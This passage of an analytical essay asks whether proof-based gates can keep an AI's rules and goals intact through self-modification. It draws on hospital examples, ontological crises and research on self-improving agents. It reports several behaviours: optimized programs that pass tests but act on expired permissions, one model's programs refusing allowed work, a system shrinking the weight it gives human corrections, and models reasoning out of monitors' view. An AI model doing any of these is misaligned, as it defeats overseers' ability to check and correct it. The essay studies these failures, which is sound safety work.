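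### Rules that depend on what the system believes

The rule "Never open this valve" is belief-independent, so looking at the valve is enough to check whether the system obeyed it. The rule "Never approve an order you expect to cause harm" is belief-dependent, because compliance depends on what the system predicted.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI to screen drug orders. For each order, a predictor estimates the probability of serious harm, and the AI approves the order only if the estimate is below a fixed limit. Of 10,000 orders, 100 are dangerous. With the old predictor, the AI blocks 99 of the dangerous orders and wrongly blocks 500 of the 9,900 safe ones. With an upgraded predictor, it blocks 90 dangerous orders and 100 safe ones.

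| | Old predictor | New predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders approved | 1 | 10 |
| Safe orders blocked | 500 | 100 |
| Total errors | 501 | 110 |
| Breaches of the rule | 0 | 0 |

Both versions obey the rule on every order, but the upgrade raises the number of dangerous approvals from 1 to 10. A gate could prove that they obey it from the few lines of code that compare the estimate with the limit. Like the Simplex proof, this proof holds for any predictor, including one that rates every order as harmless.

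The upgrade cuts total errors from 501 to 110, so a gate that required higher overall accuracy would accept it too. The hospital needs to protect the specific ability to recognize dangerous orders. It could remove the reference to belief by changing the rule to "never approve an order that causes harm", but both predictors break that rule, so a gate that enforced it strictly would reject them both.

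The boundary between the two kinds of rule isn't perfectly sharp. A payment routine has to recognize a valid approval code, and the monitor in a car has to measure the distance to the wall. These judgements stay reliable through an upgrade because a fixed component makes them, whereas in the hospital the upgrade replaces the component that makes the judgement.

### A permission that had expired

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, produced a similar failure in an experiment. They had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that act only with permission. The models tried to make the programs use fewer resources while obeying the same rules. A program can save work by storing the answer to "is this allowed?" and checking again only when the permission's version number changes. Programs that did this passed all the initial tests.

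After four generations, the researchers added a new kind of permission that depends on someone else's. If that person's permission ends, the dependent one ends too, but its version number stays the same. A program that relies on the version number then keeps acting on a permission that has ended. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized, 22 became unsafe. The original programs, which check the permission every time, all stayed correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse work that was allowed, and Qwen3 Coder's had no problems.

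The gate in this experiment used tests, but a proof could have failed in the same way. The proof would have had to assume that the version number changes whenever the permission does, which was true when the gate accepted the program but later became false. The optimized programs weren't worse at reasoning in general. They saved money by relying on this assumption, which the originals did not need.

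### The same goal with worse beliefs

Goal preservation has the same weakness. An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the action a with the highest value of

sum over outcomes x of P(x | a) · u(x)

The goal fixes only u, which ranks the outcomes. Suppose the hospital's AI has the goal of minimizing harm to patients, and an upgrade leaves this goal unchanged but lowers the AI's estimate of how often two drugs interact. Pursuing the same goal, the old version blocks the combination and the new one approves it.

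Everitt and colleagues showed that realistic agents make only harmless modifications, but their result assumes perfect knowledge and perfect choices. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when these assumptions are slightly wrong. The paper's agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step, so its discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99.

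If the agent chooses perfectly but its beliefs about the environment can be wrong by up to ε, the worst-case loss is, up to a constant factor,

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

With γ = 0.99, this is about 18 out of 100 for ε = 0.001, and over 99 for ε = 0.01, so small errors of belief can cause large losses. But Tětek and colleagues also prove that self-modification doesn't make this loss larger, because the agent keeps doing what is best according to its nearly correct beliefs. This is encouraging for the proposal, but the result requires the error to stay below ε forever. A gate that doesn't check the quality of reasoning can't guarantee this, since each upgrade may increase the error.

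Errors of choice are worse. If the agent's beliefs are right but it sometimes picks an action up to ε worse than the best, the worst-case loss after t steps is

the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ)

This grows exponentially. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it reaches the full 100 after about 920 steps. This happens because the agent discounts the future. Losing everything 920 steps from now counts as a loss of less than 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size may accept a self-modification that leads to such a loss. This is a worst case, in an unusually dangerous setting where the agent can modify itself in any way and nobody can correct it. Still, it supports the objection in *Understanding Trust* that a property rarely persists in isolation, because here a slight flaw in how the agent chooses is enough to undermine its pursuit of the goal.

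### Upgrades that damage the ability to learn

An upgrade can also leave a system's current predictions unchanged but make its later ones worse. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study changes that raise a system's measured utility but destroy the conditions under which it can learn from data. They later published this work as *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2026).

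The argument uses the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a set of prediction rules is. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "dangerous if the dose is above k" have VC dimension 1, because no such rule can label a dose of 5 dangerous and a dose of 10 safe. A learner that may declare any list of patients to be at risk has an infinite VC dimension. It can fit every past case by memorizing it, but the hospital learns nothing about the next patient from that fit.

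A self-modifying learner may change the set of rules from which it chooses. Wang and colleagues prove that it remains guaranteed to learn from any source of data if and only if some finite number K bounds the VC dimension of every set it can reach through modifications it would accept. A number of examples roughly proportional to (K + ln(1/δ))/ε² is then enough to come within ε of the best available rule with probability 1 − δ. If no such K exists, no number of examples is enough for every source of data.

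They also prove that a self-improving agent can cross this boundary by following its utility function. That result is much less surprising because the function rewards flexibility itself, as well as fitting the data. The agent therefore keeps accepting changes as long as it can always find a more flexible set of rules that fits its data. The boundary doesn't depend on this reward, but its practical relevance is limited because any learner on fixed hardware can represent only finitely many rules and so has a finite VC dimension. In practice, the question is how flexible the learner is compared with the amount of data it has. Large neural networks often predict well even when they are far more flexible than these guarantees allow. Wang and colleagues reply that the risk builds up over hundreds of self-modifications, which is plausible, but their experiments are too small to establish it.

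Their remedy is a gate with two conditions. With m training examples and n separate validation examples, it accepts a change only if

- validation error of the new rule ≤ validation error of the old rule − (2ε + τ);
- the new rule comes from a fixed set with VC dimension at most K(m).

Here ε limits how far the measured error of any rule in that set can be from its true error, and it is proportional to √((K(m) + ln(1/δ))/n). Since each of the two measurements can be wrong by at most ε, a measured drop of 2ε + τ means the true error has fallen by at least τ. If the error starts at 0.45 and the best possible is 0.35, a margin of τ = 0.01 allows at most ten changes. A designer can permit more by raising K as data accumulate.

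The first condition requires a proven improvement, so the gate does not check safety alone. With enough validation data, it would also accept the dangerous hospital upgrade, because that upgrade lowers the overall error from about 5% to 1%. To reject it, the hospital would have to measure the error on dangerous orders separately.

In one experiment, a classifier could make itself more flexible by raising the degree of a polynomial. Under both conditions, it stopped after a few changes and had a test error of 0.350. The researchers had flipped 35% of the labels at random, so no rule could be expected to do much better. A version with neither condition, which accepted every more flexible model that fitted the training data at least as well, ended at 0.409. Because the versions differed in both conditions, the comparison doesn't show how much the limit on flexibility contributed.

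The guarantee is also demanding. With K = 31, 60 validation examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.75. If the constant in front of it were 1, the error would have to fall by more than 1.5, which is impossible because the error can't exceed 1. The experiment uses a constant of 0.10, which reduces the requirement to about 0.15 plus the margin, but the theorem doesn't justify a constant that small.

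### Whether a system can still be corrected

In a position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same researchers (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) extend this argument to safety. They argue that behavioural tests describe only the current version of a system, and that a system able to rewrite how it learns may keep passing them while corrections have less and less effect on it. They therefore want a self-modifying system to behave well now and also to remain "teachable", meaning that after any permitted series of changes it can still take in corrections and new constraints and apply them beyond the cases it was shown.

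Their simplest example is a system that learns from two signals, its reward for completing tasks and the corrections people give it. Over several upgrades, it reduces the weight on corrections almost to zero. It still gets better at its tasks and still runs the procedure for learning from corrections, but the corrections hardly change anything. The researchers hypothesize that self-modifying systems will tend to drift this way because corrections often reduce the reward a system can expect. The underlying loss of flexibility does occur in ordinary neural networks, which can lose the ability to learn when they train for a long time on changing data.

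The experiment in the position paper gives only weak support. One classifier stopped training at a fixed limit, and another continued well past it. Their accuracy was almost the same, 0.917 and 0.915. After the same corrections, the first improved by 0.0050 on new cases and the second by 0.0044. The reported spreads, 0.0039 and 0.0033, are several times larger than the 0.0006 difference between those improvements. Also, neither classifier chose its own modifications.

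Suppose a hospital discovers a dangerous drug interaction and gives its AI 50 corrected orders. One version of the AI learns to recognize the interaction in new patients, while another memorizes the 50 orders and keeps approving similar dangerous ones. Both versions obeyed every rule and had the same miss rate the day before the corrections, so a gate that checked only rules and current predictions couldn't have told them apart then.

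Wang and colleagues propose a "learnability floor" to deal with this. The gate applies a fixed batch of corrections to a copy of the successor, measures how much the copy improves on related cases, and rejects the upgrade if the improvement is too small. They add that the gate must be outside the part of the system the AI can edit. The floor also needs a rule about who may give corrections, since a system that learned readily from everyone would also learn from an attacker.

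### Testing only the abilities that the rules need

Defenders of the proposal can accept all this and add a short list of predictive abilities that must not decline. For the hospital, the list might contain only the AI's ability to catch dangerous orders, measured by the share it misses. Nobody would need to define better reasoning in general, and the predictor could get worse at anything the rules don't use.

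This is the most promising reply, but the gate has to estimate a miss rate instead of proving it. If a predictor misses none of 299 dangerous test orders, the hospital can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 1%. But a predictor that misses exactly 1%, as the old one did, would pass this test about one time in twenty. The hospital therefore needs many more dangerous test orders or must accept a somewhat higher miss rate.

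The losses a tolerance permits can add up over a series of upgrades. If each new version may catch one percentage point fewer dangerous orders than the version before it, nine upgrades can reduce the share the AI catches from 99% to 90% without any being rejected. The gate should compare every successor with the same fixed standard.

Test scores also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues let a self-improving system choose programs by their old scores, and in 22 of 48 runs it kept using an unsafe program after the permissions changed, although its archive contained a correct one every time. Updating the scores removed all the unsafe choices on the main tests, but three of the 48 programs were still unsafe on separate tests with new combinations of events. Pu and colleagues warn more generally that a measure can become invalid as systems change, and that a guarantee for one improvement process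 needs checking again once that process has changed. Such checks needn't rule out useful upgrades. In the main study by Zhang and colleagues, programs under full testing ended up fully correct and still cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of the tests.

The hospital could prove part of this requirement by keeping the old predictor and approving only orders that both predictors accept. On the same 10,000 orders, the combined system can't approve more than one dangerous order, however bad the new predictor is. But it also blocks at least the 500 safe orders that the old predictor blocks, so the hospital loses the main benefit of the upgrade. And the old predictor may be useless for a drug that came onto the market after its training.

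### Doing nothing when uncertain

Another reply is that the system should refuse to act whenever it is unsure. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a rule of this kind for an AI that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. Let p be the predicted probability of harm if the system gives its answer, and q the probability if it stays silent. It withholds the answer, and can switch to a safe fallback, when

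ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)) > α

for a chosen limit α. The comparison with q is useful in a hospital, where withholding treatment can also do harm. If a drug would raise the risk of serious harm from 1% to 2%, the left-hand side is about 0.7. If the patient has a severe infection and the drug would lower the risk from 30% to 5%, it is about −2.1, so the rule favours giving the drug.

But both p and q are predictions, so the rule is belief-dependent and an upgrade can weaken it. Bengio and colleagues prove, under assumptions about training, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous because it underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Their proof doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and the nine additional dangerous orders that the hospital's new predictor approves could easily be such mistakes. Their safety argument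 also relies on much the same training constraints as their accuracy argument, so it is unlikely to be a good model for a gate that checks safety and ignores accuracy.

Refusing when uncertain helps only if the predictor is uncertain when its predictions are likely to be wrong. A predictor that has never learned about an interaction may be very confident that an order involving it is harmless.

Refusal can also do more harm than it prevents. Suppose the hospital's AI holds back the 1,000 orders it is least sure about, including all ten dangerous ones it would otherwise approve. If the delay seriously harms 2% of the other 990 patients, it harms about 20 people to protect ten. Sending these orders to a pharmacist would reduce the harm, if the pharmacist has time to review them. Zhang and colleagues avoid rewarding refusal by counting a program as repaired only if it also completes the allowed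 work.

Their experiments also show that a gate needs a plan for when the current program and all its proposed replacements fail the tests. This happened in 14 cases, each with two proposed replacements. A gate that only rejected the proposals left the unsafe program running in all 14, while one that restored the original program ended the violations in all of them. After a different change to the permissions, however, every stored program failed, and the system had to pause until it had a new one that passed.

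### Using only belief-independent rules

Designers could also avoid the problem by using only rules that don't depend on the system's expectations. The hospital could set a maximum dose for each drug and keep a fixed table of combinations that the AI may never approve. No upgrade of the predictor would weaken these limits. This works well when a few identifiable actions cause most of the harm, as with payments or collisions with the ground.

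A fixed rule covers only what the people who wrote it anticipated. The table can't list a dangerous combination that nobody has discovered, and a normal dose may be dangerous for a patient with an unusual illness. If the AI approves everything the table allows, the hospital loses whatever additional protection the predictor gave. Fixed rules can also cause harm directly. "Never open this valve" is a good rule until the pressure in the tank rises and opening the valve is the only way to release it. Adding an exception for emergencies makes the rule depend on recognizing an emergency. A simple pressure gauge may be enough for the tank, but nothing so simple can recognize every medical emergency.

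### How much of "reasons no worse" comes back

The gate therefore has to check some of the system's reasoning for safety. Predictions that the rules depend on must not become less accurate in cases where a mistake does harm, and they must still improve when people correct them. If the system also chooses its own upgrades, the gate has to check its judgement of those upgrades too, because of the errors of choice that Tětek and colleagues describe. The rest of its reasoning can get worse without making these rules less effective.

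For a narrow system, these requirements are much easier to specify than improvement in general. The hospital can require that the AI miss at most 1% of dangerous orders of a stated kind, and that after 50 corrected examples of a new interaction it recognize at least 90% of further cases. It can measure both, because it eventually learns which orders harmed patients. This assumes that the successor still works with something like the hospital's categories. The hospital can't prove the results in advance, although it could for a payment rule, so it has to accept some risk of error, and its gate is no longer strictly sound.

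The advantage shrinks as the rules get broader. To obey the rule "cause no serious harm", an AI that runs laboratories or advises governments has to make predictions about medicine, engineering, politics and how people will react. A list of the abilities it needs for that would cover most of what people mean by good reasoning, and would be almost as hard to write as a definition of good reasoning.

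## What happens to a goal or rule when the system replaces its concepts?

The hospital can measure how many dangerous orders its AI misses because the AI and the specification both use the concepts of drugs, doses and patients. These concepts are part of the AI's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to represent the world. An upgrade may give the AI a different ontology, and the specification then refers to things that the AI's model no longer contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, which an agent has to resolve before it can plan towards its goal.

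### A machine that makes diamonds

The standard example, from the online reference work Arbital's entry *Ontology identification problem*, is an AI with the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal looks easy to specify, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about atomic nuclei. Their AI models the world as a collection of atoms, each with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The utility function U counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

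The AI then learns from new experiments that atoms consist of smaller parts. Its best model now describes protons, neutrons and electrons, and contains no type-6 objects. A person in this position would probably conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding. De Blanc's method is a candidate formula for it in very small models, so Arbital's statement that nobody has even a candidate is slightly too strong.

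Arbital uses "unknown substrate" for the problem that designers may not know what the world is made of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may be made of something else. It uses "unknown representation" for the problem that designers may not know where the AI's model represents a diamond, even if they know exactly what a diamond is.

A complete theory of physics would tell designers what the world is made of, but not how an AI represents it. Roughly speaking, AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and relies on those that predict them best. Its designers can interpret the predictions because these have to match the signal from AIXI's camera. But a program can store its picture of the world in any format, so there is no general rule for working out from its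 code how many diamonds that world contains.

Unknown representation is also likely to cause trouble sooner. According to Arbital, an AI will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics. The hospital could face this problem without any advance in medicine. Suppose the old predictor outputs a number labelled "probability of serious harm", while its successor simulates how several hundred quantities in the patient's body will change over the next week. The successor may be more accurate, but none of its quantities is called "serious harm". Someone has to decide which simulated weeks count as serious harm before the old limit can apply.

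### The same formula with a different meaning

A gate that checks for goal preservation might compare the goal's formula before and after the upgrade. In the diamond AI, the instruction "maximise U" and the definition of U would both be the same. But U takes the AI's model as its input, and that model has changed.

If the new model contains no type-6 objects, U is 0 in every situation that the model can describe. An AI that is certain of the new model then has no reason to prefer one action to another. If it still gives the old physics one chance in a million, that possibility determines its choices, because its actions can change the count only if the old physics is true. The old physics could still fit the evidence if, for example, the world consisted of indivisible atoms and the AI's observations came from a giant computer, built from those atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics.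 The AI would then try to make diamonds in the world outside this computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what behaviour would result.

U can also end up counting the wrong objects. Suppose the new model labels each atom by the total number of protons and neutrons in its nucleus. Ordinary carbon then has the label 12, and a light form of lithium has the label 6. The formula still counts atoms labelled 6, so it now rewards the AI for lithium atoms with four lithium neighbours.

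A prohibition is easier to prove safe when the new version lacks the concepts it mentions. Suppose the hospital's rule is that the AI must never approve a record that lists both drug A and drug B. The new version converts each order into a list of expected effects on the body before it decides, so its records contain no drug names. A gate can prove that the new version never approves a record that lists both drugs, and the proof is valid even though patients receive both. A rule that a model's written reasoning must never contain a plan to deceive people can fail in the same way, because a model can reason without writing its reasoning down. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the article, GPT-6 Astra can do this with mathematics problems that take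 a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

A stricter gate could reject any upgrade that leaves one of the rule's terms with nothing to refer to. This would catch the missing drug names but not the lithium case, where the term still refers to something. It would also reject every upgrade that replaces an old concept with a better one, which would keep the AI at the level of understanding it had when the designers wrote the rule.

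### Questions that the old goal never settled

Rebinding can also force a choice that the old goal left open. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons. The old model couldn't distinguish the two kinds of atom, so the old goal doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. Both answers agree with the old goal in every case the old model could describe, so a gate has no basis for proving that one of them preserves the goal.

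Few people would care about the answer for diamonds, but Arbital compares the question to whether a chimpanzee is a person. If a rule protects persons, and the new model describes minds in terms of brain regions and particular abilities, a new definition of "person" has to specify how many of these are enough. That choice is a moral judgement, even if it looks like a technical detail of the upgrade.

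The AI could ask its programmers about such cases. But if its goal describes programmers as beings made of carbon atoms, it may not find any once it models the world as quantum fields. The rules about who may correct or stop the system also depend on the concept of a person, so they need rebinding to the new concepts before anyone can rely on them to supervise the rest of the rebinding.

A commenter on Arbital's entry objects that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example, in which designers are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. The commenter argues that a realistic system would learn what a programmer is from experience, and that the same learning process would find programmers again under the new physics. This is a good reason to doubt that every advanced AI will go through a crisis as abrupt as the diamond maker's. It gives less support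 to the proposal to prove safety, because a proof needs an exact statement of the rule. If the system learns its concept of a person from examples, the gate can test whether the successor classifies those examples the same way, but it can't prove that the two versions agree on cases outside those examples.

### Translating a goal from one small model to another

A designer with both models in hand could try to translate the goal by comparing how the models behave. The method in de Blanc's paper does this for finite state models. Such a model has a finite number of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. A model with n states consists of:

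- an n × n matrix Tˣ for each action x, containing the probability of moving from any state to any other;
- a matrix A, containing the probability of each observation in each state.

The old model, O₀, and the new one, O₁, must have the same actions and observations. The utility function U assigns a number to each state of O₀, but the agent needs a number for each state of O₁.

The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. φ doesn't have to choose a single old state. It can spread its probability over several, and the new utility of a state s is then the average

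U₁(s) = sum over old states r of φ(r | s) · U(r)

To find φ, the method also uses a map in the opposite direction, written φ⁻¹ although it needn't be an exact inverse. If both maps are good, each model can simulate the other. For example, to predict the effect of action x in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model with φ, apply T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. This should give nearly the same answer as applying T₁ˣ directly. The two models should also predict similar observations in corresponding states.

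The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution q is from another, p. It is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all outcomes. It equals 0 if the two are identical and grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that p makes likely. Let D be the total of these divergences over the columns of two matrices. The method chooses the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

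The printed formula has an extra factor in each of its two observation terms, which would give the matrices different sizes, but de Blanc's explanation in words makes the intended version clear. That version doesn't depend on the names of the states, so if the two models differ only in how they label their states, a map that matches the states one to one brings the total to 0.

In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into a wall. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for that square and 0 for the others. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

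A program that started from random maps and improved them in small steps found several different solutions, each better than all similar ones. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| New square | Old square it corresponds to | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

So the agent should still go to the right end, which is what most people would expect.

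The translation is much worse in the middle of the corridor. Suppose the agent moves right from new square 3 to new square 4. φ places it on old square 2 or 3 with nearly equal probability, and the move takes it to old square 3 or 4. The map back turns old square 3 into new square 4 with probability 0.715, and old square 4 into new square 5. The predicted probability of the correct square is therefore only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 36%, while that of the right end, which the agent can't reach in one move, is almost 50%. De Blanc's assessment that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle, where new square 3 comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276.

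These errors don't matter for a goal at the end of the corridor, but they would matter for a safety rule about the middle. Suppose a fragile pipe runs under the third of the four old squares, and the agent must never stand there. That square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the new corridor, square 3 is two steps from the left end and square 4 is one step from the right end. The map matches square 4 to the forbidden square with probability 1, and square 3 with probability 0.496. A gate that forbids only squares with a probability above one half would let the agent stand on square 3. But if the designers located the pipe by counting from the left, it is under square 3. Comparing the two models can't show which square is above the pipe, because neither model includes the pipe.

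De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It is ad hoc, covers only one class of models, and takes too much computation for large ones. The two maps for the corridor contain 40 numbers in total, but maps between two models with a million states each would contain two trillion, and a model that records 100 independent yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states. De Blanc leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors, and when the models are continuous or use time steps of different lengths. Another open question is whether the agent should have two separate models or a single one in which only some states have a utility and the agent has to work out the rest.

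The method also needs the new model as an explicit list of states and transitions, which nobody has for a large neural network. With such a list, it can find the state that corresponds to "right end" without labels. This partly solves the problem of unknown representation.

Designers might describe a family of possible models in advance and translate the utility function into each of them before switching the agent on. This would suit a gate, because people could inspect the translations while they still understood both the old and new models. But it covers only the kinds of model that the designers thought of, as with the car models that Fulton and Platzer's engineers prepare beforehand. More general conditions for a faithful translation would have to apply to ontologies that nobody foresaw.

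### Values that don't depend on the lowest level

Jewellers went on selling diamonds after physicists discovered the atomic nucleus. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a general explanation for why such a discovery needn't change what people value. Everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs instead of quarks. People don't define their values in terms of the lowest level, so their values can stay the same when their beliefs about that level change radically.

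This suggests that designers should write rules at the level people care about. One of de Blanc's examples is an agent that has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature. If its designers define temperature by the movement of atoms, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning once the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects. A goal about how warm the room is is much more likely to survive. The travel assistant's payment rule is safer still, since it refers to accounts and approval codes, which no discovery in physics will affect.

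The reply works only if the successor keeps the high-level model and connects it correctly to its more detailed ones. Demski and Garrabrant point out that models at different levels don't match perfectly and may contradict each other. A contradiction may be harmless, because high-level models are only approximations, or one of the models may be wrong. They add that standard probability theory doesn't explain well how to move between levels. An AI can also stop using a high-level concept because it predicts better without it, as the hospital's new predictor did with "serious harm".

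The reply fails when the high level itself changes. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge this in a footnote, saying they would also like to be able to explain what happens to values in that case. Such a change needn't involve a deep discovery. Suppose the hospital's successor stops approving separate orders and instead adjusts every patient's infusion every few seconds. Patients, drugs and doses still exist, but orders don't, so a rule against approving dangerous orders prohibits nothing. The rule failed even though it was already written at a high level, because it described a way of organising treatment that the successor no longer uses.

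### Chess concepts that people had to learn from a machine

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between the program's internal representations and human chess concepts. This is some evidence that real systems can develop concepts like ours without copying them, at least where the rules of a game define much of what matters.

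The correspondence may weaken in the parts of a network that matter most for good play. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers might still contain these concepts in a form that the method misses. That would be another case of unknown representation for a gate that has to find the concept.

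In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They represented a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. AlphaZero chooses moves by comparing possible continuations, so they searched for directions along which its preferred continuation scored consistently higher, or consistently lower, than worse ones. They kept the number of nonzero components in each direction as small as possible. For the search, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed.

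This produced many candidates, which the researchers filtered in two steps. They first tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tested whether each remaining concept was new to people by checking whether they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

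Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts, each studying three or four. They first solved puzzles that called for these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles without names or explanations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

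| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, a net gain of eleven puzzles implies a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The gain is probably still real, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported. The study also had no comparison group that trained on unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may come from easier puzzles or from a general readiness to look for strange moves. The researchers mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept.

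One of the puzzles shows some of what the grandmasters had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to attack it. Only then did AlphaZero retreat the bishop to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for White to give up its queen for a bishop and a knight several moves later, a trade of nine points for six by the usual count. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

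This is good evidence that a machine can have useful concepts that experts lack, and moderate evidence that experts can learn some of them. It isn't an example of an ontological crisis, because AlphaZero still plays with the same pieces on the same board, and its new concepts mostly combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. A rule such as "never give up the queen" would still mean the same thing, even if it ruled out some of the best moves.

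The study is less encouraging about writing rules in a machine's new concepts. The grandmasters learned to choose better moves, but nobody produced a definition. The researchers warn that their own descriptions may not fully capture the concepts, and they find it hard to see what the puzzles for a single concept have in common. A supervisor could use this kind of knowledge to judge a particular decision, but a gate needs a statement precise enough to appear in a proof. The researchers also filtered for concepts that another network could learn from a few examples, so the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's other concepts people could learn. Even with this selection, some of the best players in the world missed more than half of the final puzzles. A hospital that expected its staff to learn a successor's concepts would need comparable experts, and they might have to start again after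 every upgrade.

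## Can the old rules be translated into the new concepts?

Before a gate can prove that a successor with new concepts obeys an old rule, someone has to translate the rule into those concepts. The proof covers only the translated rule, so if the translation is wrong, the successor can obey it and still do what the designers meant to forbid.

Logicians have worked out when a theory can define a term it doesn't already contain. Their results describe precisely what form a translation takes, but they are much less useful for judging whether the translated rule means what the old rule meant.

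### What a definition has to do

Take the term "serious harm", which the hospital's successor has replaced with quantities such as blood pressure, oxygen level and drug concentration. An explicit definition of the old term has the form

for every x: x is a case of serious harm ↔ φ(x)

where φ uses only the new model's vocabulary. For example, φ might state that the patient's oxygen level stays below a certain limit for more than ten minutes.

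The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* gives two requirements. Let L be the new language and L⁺ be L with the old term and its definition added.

- Eliminability: for every formula of L⁺, L⁺ proves it equivalent to some formula of L.
- Conservativeness: if L⁺ proves a formula of L, then L already proves it.

Eliminability lets the gate rewrite the whole rule in the new vocabulary. Conservativeness prevents a translation from adding unproved claims about the world. Suppose engineers add the statements "an order is harmful exactly if it raises the drug concentration above 5" and "the AI never approves a harmful order". Together they imply that no approved order raises the concentration above 5. Nobody has proved this about the successor, so the second statement can't be part of a definition. If the gate accepted both statements as a translation, its safety proof would assume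 the claim it is supposed to prove.

A definition can meet both requirements and still be useless. If "serious harm" means a body temperature above 500 degrees, the gate can easily prove that the AI never causes it. The encyclopedia also classifies definitions by how well they fit existing usage. A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, and intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones. The hospital can check its records for actual counterexamples. But a new planner may produce outcomes that have never occurred, so the definition has to be right for every outcome the system could cause.

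Cases that nobody meant the term to cover need particular care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians sometimes treat division by zero as a "don't care" case and stipulate that the result is 0. This completes the definition but makes some meaningless statements true. In a safety rule, it can create a loophole. Suppose the hospital allows at most one serious harm per thousand orders. If a successor adjusts infusions instead of approving orders, the number of orders is zero, so the stipulated harm rate is zero no matter how many patients it harms.

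### When a definition must exist

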